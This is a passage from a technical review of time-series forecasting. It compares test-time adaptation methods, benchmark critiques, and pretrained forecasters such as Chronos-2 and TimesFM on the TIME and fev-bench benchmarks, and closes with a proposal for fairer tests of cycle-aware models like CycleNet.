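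The paper adds two simpler methods for comparison. One runs six recursive least-squares filters, which are close relatives of the Kalman filter, and takes the median of their six forecasts and the frozen model's forecast. The other, ELF, fits a linear forecaster to recent data and combines its forecasts with the frozen model's, weighting them according to the two models' errors. All methods used PatchTST with 96 steps of input and a horizon of 24. The MSE values in the table are not comparable with those in earlier tables because the models trained on only the first quarter of each record.

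| Dataset | Frozen | TAFAS | COSA | PETSA | DynaTTA | Least-squares filters | ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 1.524 | 1.403 | 1.024 | 1.502 | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.562 |
| ETTh2 | 1.373 | 1.386 | 1.734 | 1.441 | 1.488 | 1.508 | 1.065 |
| Weather | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.610 |
| Electricity | 4.755 | 4.807 | 5.525 | 6.622 | 5.456 | 4.758 | – |
| Traffic | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.460 | – | 0.410 | – |

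The four published methods clearly helped only on ETTm1, where the frozen model was so poor that a seasonal naive forecast beat it with an MSE of 0.963. TAFAS's 0.5% gain on Traffic was the largest statistically significant gain on the other datasets, and it became a loss when outcomes arrived later. On Electricity, all four methods made the forecasts worse.

Mistakes also did more damage when outcomes arrived late. On ETTh2, COSA's error rose from 1.734 to 2.130 when outcomes became available after 96 hours instead of 24. ELF did no significant harm there, because its weighting shifted back towards the frozen model as its own forecasts deteriorated. Choosing the filter with the lowest recent error is a cruder form of the weighting that won the electricity competition, and it did badly. With DLinear on ETTh2, it gave an MSE of 2.75, compared with 1.29 without updating, because a failing filter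 stayed in use until its errors became known.

Kim and colleagues report that TAFAS is most effective in long-term forecasting, but a 24-step test is too short to check this. A 720-step forecast cannot be fully compared with the actual values until at least 720 steps have passed, which is 30 times the minimum wait for a 24-step forecast.

Updating a cycle directly, as Holt–Winters does, would avoid much of this delay, because each new reading immediately shows the error in the entry for its phase. If each reading corrects a third of the error, a weekly table would be 80% of the way to a new shape after four weeks, before the end of the first 720-hour forecast issued under lockdown. But changing CycleNet's table alone could make a backbone trained with the old one less accurate. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026), which uses a different kind of model, also measures errors as soon as new readings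 arrive, but learns how to correct them later.

### ECHO

*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) corrects the forecasts of large models pretrained on time series from many fields. It makes two separate corrections and needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

For the first correction, ECHO finds the 20 training windows most similar to the current one, takes an average of what followed them using learned weights, and moves the forecast part of the way towards the result. For example, if the model forecasts 100, the last reading was 90 and similar windows were followed by a rise of 20, the historical forecast is 110. With a learned strength of 0.3, the corrected forecast is 103.

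The second correction uses a linear map, fitted to the model's past errors, to predict the error in each new forecast from the Fourier coefficients of the window and the forecast. ECHO refits this map periodically, using only forecasts whose full horizon has passed. It averages the two corrected forecasts, giving more weight to whichever correction has been more accurate.

With 512 steps of input and a horizon of 64, ECHO reduced MSE for all five models on all nine datasets, by 9.3% on average. Zhang and colleagues tested longer horizons with only one model, Google's TimesFM 2.5, and found average reductions of 6.9% at 96 steps and 8.5% at 720. At 720 steps, MSE fell from 0.315 to 0.235 on Solar-Energy but rose from 0.205 to 0.209 on Electricity.

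Most of this gain must come from what the error correction learned about each dataset before the test began, rather than from adapting to change, because keeping it fixed after its initial training reduced accuracy only slightly. The error correction can also learn patterns that don't recur. On exchange rates, using it alone raised the MSE from 0.059 to 0.070, although the full system lowered the MSE to 0.056.

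The historical correction would have helped little in March 2020, since its memory contains only training data and no earlier lockdown. None of the usual benchmarks contains data on human activity from that year, so they cannot show how accurately ECHO or CycleNet would have forecast demand during the lockdowns. *A global hourly electricity demand dataset for studying power system resiliency* would allow such a test, because it combines hourly demand in 35 countries, up to 2024, with a daily index of how strict each country's restrictions were.

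## Cycle-aware models against simple and pretrained forecasters

The evidence for CycleNet and its successors comes mostly from average errors on the same dozen datasets. Since 2025, several research groups have examined how much one can conclude from these averages. Others have built new benchmarks, on which large pretrained forecasters now lead.

### How small choices change the winner

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, retrained five leading models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer (a 2024 Transformer). Most of these models had ranked first in nearly all the comparisons in their own papers. For example, PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5% of settings, and TimeXer in 85.7%. Brigato and colleagues gave every model the same number of tuning trials (40), covering the look-back window (96 to 512 steps),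 learning rate and model size. They trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets.

With equal tuning, the differences between the models almost disappeared. Ranked by MSE, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer each had an average rank of 2.93, TimeMixer 3.00 and DLinear 3.21. Five equally good models would each average 3.

Brigato and colleagues then left out one dataset or one horizon at a time to see whether the winner changed. The table gives average MSE. The last four rows use only the ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange.

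| Data included | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | **0.57** |
| Without MotorImagery | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | **0.48** |
| Six datasets, without 96 steps | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| Six datasets, without 192 steps | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| Six datasets, without 336 steps | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
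| Six datasets, without 720 steps | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

iTransformer's 20% lead over TimeXer comes almost entirely from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings. DLinear's win has an odder cause. The four averages imply that its error was 0.68 at 336 steps but only 0.47 at 720. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so DLinear probably had one very poor result at 336 steps, and dropping that horizon put it first. The table omits TimeMixer because it failed to converge properly on Exchange, which raised its average MSE over the 14 datasets to 2,408.

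Tuning matters as much as the choice of data. It cut DLinear's MSE on Weather at 96 steps by 15%, from 0.198 with standard settings to 0.168, whereas CycleNet's largest lead over the best competing model in its main comparison was 6%. That comparison gave every model 96 steps of input, a practice that *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) criticises. Equal windows favour models that need little history. The benefit of CycleNet's table, for example, shrinks as the window gets longer.

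Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) later extended the work to eight models and about 5,000 networks in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* and reached the same conclusion.

### Testing for chance

Brigato and colleagues also built a model of their own, iPatch, to show how easily a new design can look like a winner. It cuts the window into cycles and applies attention first between channels and then between cycles. iPatch had the best average rank of six models, 3.07. To check whether chance could explain the ranking, they used the Friedman test. For N datasets and k models with average ranks R, its statistic is

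χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) · Σ (R − (k + 1)/2)²

Across 14 datasets, the six models had average ranks of 3.71, 3.50, 3.71, 3.57, 3.43 and 3.07, which gives a Friedman statistic of 1.14. Six equally good models would produce at least this much spread 95% of the time.

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each does better. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues count as a significant improvement (p = 0.05). However, six models form 15 pairs, and even if all six were equally good, we would expect about one pair to reach that level by chance, so the result is weak evidence that iPatch is better.

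In CycleNet's published results, CycleNet/MLP has a lower average MSE than iTransformer on five of eight datasets, and also beats TimeMixer on five. By the same test, two equally accurate models would split eight datasets at least that unevenly 73% of the time. Adding the cycle table to a normalised linear layer lowers the error on seven of the eight datasets. If the table made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time.

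The sign test ignores the size of each difference, though. The table reduces error on Electricity by 21%, which is far more than the variation between runs, so chance can't explain it. The published results are good evidence that the table helps on particular datasets, but only weak evidence for a general ranking of models.

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, add that comparisons of whole architectures overlook basic design choices and how they interact. For example, PAMod differs from TQNet in its embeddings, its treatment of channels and its training loss, so a lower error doesn't show which difference helped. Lin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training the same backbone with and without the table.

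### What an average error leaves out

In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) object to researchers competing for tiny reductions in average MSE and MAE on a few datasets at fixed horizons. In their example of a typical results table, three methods from 2025 score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. They ask what has improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003.

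In their only experiment, they trained DLinear and four other models on ETTm2 and plotted the test windows whose errors were highest, lowest and closest to the average. The forecasts varied greatly in quality, which a single average hides. Some windows contain abrupt changes that no model could have predicted. *Beyond Model Ranking* addresses this by estimating how predictable each example is before judging the model, and finds that difficulty changes over time and between variables.

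A forecast without any cycle can also have a lower average error than one with a mistimed cycle. By the earlier formula for timing errors, a 12-hour wave that is more than two hours late has a higher squared error than a flat line. A grid operator might still prefer the late wave because it correctly predicts the size of the evening peak.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto therefore want researchers to check whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they support good decisions. They also suggest that a model may be right to smooth over outliers, even if this raises its MSE. Smoothing is reasonable for sensor faults, but researchers could use this argument to excuse almost any bad forecast unless they decide beforehand which readings count as faults.

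There is a good case for keeping shared benchmarks, because common data and error measures let other groups check a claim. Zeng and colleagues could show that a linear layer beat the Transformers of 2022 because all the models were tested on the same datasets. Brigato and colleagues don't want to abolish shared benchmarks either, and they relied on a shared code library for their criticism.

The choice of datasets is a more serious problem for cycle-aware models. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers test forecasters mostly on data with strong, persistent cycles, and that this obscures real progress. If a weekly pattern is the same in the training and test periods, a model that keeps it fixed after training will do at least as well as one that keeps updating it. Such data can't show how well either model forecasts when the pattern changes.

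### Pretrained forecasters and the TIME benchmark

A pretrained forecaster, also called a time series foundation model, is a large network trained on many series from different fields. It forecasts a new series from its history without any further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. CycleNet, by contrast, needs a new table and a newly trained backbone for each dataset.

Pretrained models partly make up for this with much longer inputs. Amazon's Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 steps, or 48 weeks of hourly readings, and Google's TimesFM 2.5 accepted 4,096 in the tests described below. These models can estimate a weekly cycle from the input. They may also adjust to a changed pattern as new weeks enter the input, without changing their weights.

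Pretrained forecasters are difficult to test because their training data may include the public benchmarks. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They set the forecast horizons by practical need instead of using 720 steps everywhere. For example, forecasts of free parking spaces extend four hours, a day and a week ahead, and wind forecasts stop at a week because hourly wind is too chaotic beyond that. They tested 12 pretrained models on the resulting 98 tasks.

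TIME also groups its 6,625 individual series by pattern. To measure how stable a cycle is, Qiao and colleagues extract the seasonal component with STL, cut it into single cycles and average the correlations between all pairs of cycles. Identical cycles give a value of 1. They call a series stable if its value is above the median for the whole benchmark.

The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's mean absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast so that series of different scales can be compared. Qiao and colleagues then divide each model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE over the test period. A value of 0.60 in the table means that a model's error is typically 40% lower than the naive forecast's.

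| Model (release) | Stable cycle | Unstable cycle | Strong cycle | Weak cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Oct 2025) | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Oct 2025) | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.588 | 0.664 |
| TiRex (May 2025) | 0.659 | 0.640 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Chronos-Bolt (Nov 2024) | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| Moirai (June 2024) | 0.857 | 0.715 | 0.846 | 0.718 |
| TimesFM 1.0 (May 2024) | 0.786 | 0.717 | 0.768 | 0.732 |

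Qiao and colleagues correctly conclude that pretrained models have significant advantages over the seasonal naive forecast when seasonality is unstable. However, only the older models have a clearly larger advantage on unstable cycles than on stable ones. Moirai's error is 28% below the naive forecast's on unstable cycles and 14% below it on stable ones. For Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, the advantage is slightly larger on stable cycles, so the newer models have improved most where copying the last cycle already works well.

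Suppose a series consists of a fixed cycle plus independent, normally distributed noise. The naive forecast copies the last cycle, so its error variance is twice that of a forecast of the exact cycle. On such data, no model could have a mean absolute error below 1/√2, or 0.71, times the naive forecast's. Chronos-2's ratio of 0.595 on stable cycles therefore suggests that it also predicts part of the residual, such as recent changes in level.

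The grouping is a limited test of changing cycles. "Unstable" only means below the median, and a weak cycle in noisy data can also have a low correlation between repetitions. The models also receive recent cycles as input. The results therefore don't show how well a frozen table would perform after the cycle changed.

Qiao and colleagues share the concern about average errors. Pretrained models often return nearly flat forecasts for highly variable series, and these forecasts still score well. In one example, TimesFM 2.5 had a good MASE of 0.662 but missed the spikes that dominated the series.

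### fev-bench and the current leaders

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 forecasters on 100 tasks from 96 datasets. The forecasters include simple baselines, statistical methods and models trained separately for each task. The benchmark divides each model's error on a task by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25 have a geometric mean of (0.5 × 0.8 × 1.25)^(1/3) = 0.79, so the skill score is 21%. The win rate is the chance that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task.

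The next table gives both measures for MASE. TIME's overall results use nearly the same calculation, so it shows them on the same scale.

| Forecaster | Win rate, fev-bench | Skill score, fev-bench | Skill score, TIME | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% | 33.8% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 1.9 |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 0.2 |
| Toto | 66.6% | 28.2% | 30.2% | 22.3 |
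| Moirai 2.0 | 62.4% | 27.2% | 29.7% | 0.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 61.3% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 0.3 |
| CatBoost (decision trees, trained per task) | 52.4% | 23.7% | – | 29.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (trained per task) | 45.7% | 20.5% | – | 828.8 |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 47.7% | 16.4% | – | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

The two benchmarks agree closely, so the results are less likely to depend on a lucky choice of datasets. The seasonal naive forecast's win rate is 20.0% for single-value forecasts and 19.6% for forecasts of a range of outcomes. Its opponents include weaker baselines, such as repeating the last value, so these rates don't mean that it beats a leading model on one task in five.

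Shchur and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. They recalculated the scores 1,000 times, each time drawing 100 tasks at random from the benchmark and allowing repeats. Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead, but the order of TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 was uncertain. If a model's training data overlap with a task, the benchmark replaces the model's result on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. Model developers report these overlaps themselves, so undisclosed ones could still inflate a score. Most of the fev-bench team worked at Amazon, which also makes Chronos-2, but Chronos-2 also comes first in TIME's independent ranking.

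Additional information about the future helped Chronos-2 much more than combining channels did. On 42 tasks with variables such as prices or promotions, including these variables raised its skill score for probabilistic forecasts from 40.9% to 47.0%. On 35 tasks with several channels, forecasting the channels jointly raised the score only from 54.4% to 55.0%. CycleNet's table holds information about the position in the cycle, but not about promotions or public holidays.

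The leaders change quickly. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* reports that this newer model ranks first among pretrained models on fev-bench, TIME and the older benchmark GIFT-Eval. IBM Research reported first places on GIFT-Eval for two of its models when it released them, one for forecasting single values and one for forecasting ranges. Each first place was only among models that met certain conditions, such as having no data leakage.

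Rankings can also depend heavily on the error measure. In the air-quality results of *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), the seasonal naive forecast beats five of eight pretrained models on root mean squared error but ranks eleventh of twelve forecasters on percentage error. Toto ranks last on root mean squared error and first on a measure that scores the whole predicted distribution.

None of these benchmarks includes CycleNet or its successors, but results on Electricity at a horizon of 720 hours allow a rough indirect comparison. In the ECHO experiments, the uncorrected TimesFM 2.5 had an MSE of 0.205. CycleNet/Linear had an MSE of 0.210 with 96 hours of input and 0.197 with 720. TimesFM therefore came close to CycleNet/Linear without being fitted to the dataset, although the test set-ups may differ and TimesFM's training data may have included these well-known records.

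Other evidence is mixed. The description of the NeurIPS workshop *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models* notes that carefully designed small models trained on the target data often match pretrained ones. It cites one benchmark where pretrained models do better, another where the two perform equally well, and a third where statistical methods beat deep learning on single series.

### Do Transformers learn periodicity as a rule?

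Many pretrained forecasters are Transformers, so it matters whether a Transformer can learn what repetition is or only memorises the cycles in its training data. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a network add two short digit sequences that repeat with different periods, step by step, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, adding 1, 2, 3 repeated to 1, 2 repeated gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5.

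The training problems used periods from 4 to 14 but left out all pairs in which both periods were between 8 and 11. One test used these missing pairs, so each period had appeared in training but not in that combination. Another test included periods outside 4 to 14. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs | Periods outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
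| Transformer | 94.7% | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| FANformer (adds Fourier terms) | 89.5% | 41.7% | 19.4% |
| Mamba | 49.5% | 43.1% | 45.3% |
| RWKV | 64.4% | 62.6% | 60.4% |

The Transformer had largely memorised the combinations. Increasing its depth from three layers to seven raised accuracy to 57.2% on the missing pairs but only to 32.7% on periods outside the range. Training on a narrower range of periods, with fewer pairs left out, improved accuracy on missing pairs but had almost no effect on new periods.

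Transformers that encode the relative distance between positions could continue a single repeating sequence with a new period. But they failed when the sequence doubled with each repetition, as a seasonal pattern might in a fast-growing series.

Mamba and RWKV, which process a sequence one step at a time, were less accurate on familiar pairs, but their accuracy dropped little on new ones. Liu and colleagues discount these results because neither network had learned the training problems properly. Still, RWKV was more than twice as accurate as the Transformer on both new kinds of problem, so it seems to have learned something more general.

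These were small networks trained from scratch on exact arithmetic, so the results don't transfer directly to forecasting. A pretrained forecaster can do well on TIME without a general rule for periodicity, because daily, weekly and yearly cycles are common in training data. An unusual cycle would better test whether it has such a rule. TIME's records of currents off the Australian coast may contain one, since coastal currents often follow the tides, which repeat about every 12.4 hours. Tidal cycles would also be difficult for CycleNet. With W = 24, its table would slip by about 50 minutes a day relative to the tide, while W = 149 would hold almost exactly twelve tidal cycles.

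### What a fair test would include

A fair test of a cycle-aware model would compare three versions of the same backbone: one with the learned cycle, one without it, and one that receives the hour and the day of the week as ordinary inputs instead. If the third version did as well as the first, the benefit would come from knowing the phase, not from subtracting a cycle. Researchers should tune the look-back window separately for each version, with the same budget, and allow windows longer than the longest cycle.

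The other forecasters should include a seasonal naive forecast, a linear layer with several weeks of input, a method that updates its seasonal pattern, and a recent pretrained model with the longest input it accepts. The results should also report computing requirements, including model size and training. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as CycleNet/Linear on Electricity, but needs no training on the new data.

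Eight datasets are too few for a general claim. If one model is truly better than another on 70% of all datasets, it would have to win on all eight to pass the sign test at the 5% level, and it has only a 6% chance of doing so. With fifty datasets, it would need 33 wins and have a 78% chance of getting them. The datasets should also be independent. The four ETT sets come from two transformers, so counting wins on them as four independent results overstates the evidence.

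Some of the data must contain changes whose dates are known. Hourly electricity demand from 2018 to 2021 would work well, with training data that end before March 2020. Clock changes would test for timing errors, and heart recordings would test how models handle changes in cycle length. For each case, the results should show how the error varies with time since the change, along with errors in the timing and size of the peaks. Models that update should learn from a reading only after it would have been available.

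Such a test could distinguish between explanations that current benchmarks can't. If the learned cycle lowered the error before March 2020 and raised it afterwards, while an updated version recovered the gain, the weakness would be the frozen table rather than cycle subtraction itself. If a pretrained model with a year of input did as well as CycleNet in both periods, the table would be useful mainly as a substitute for a long input history that takes less compute.
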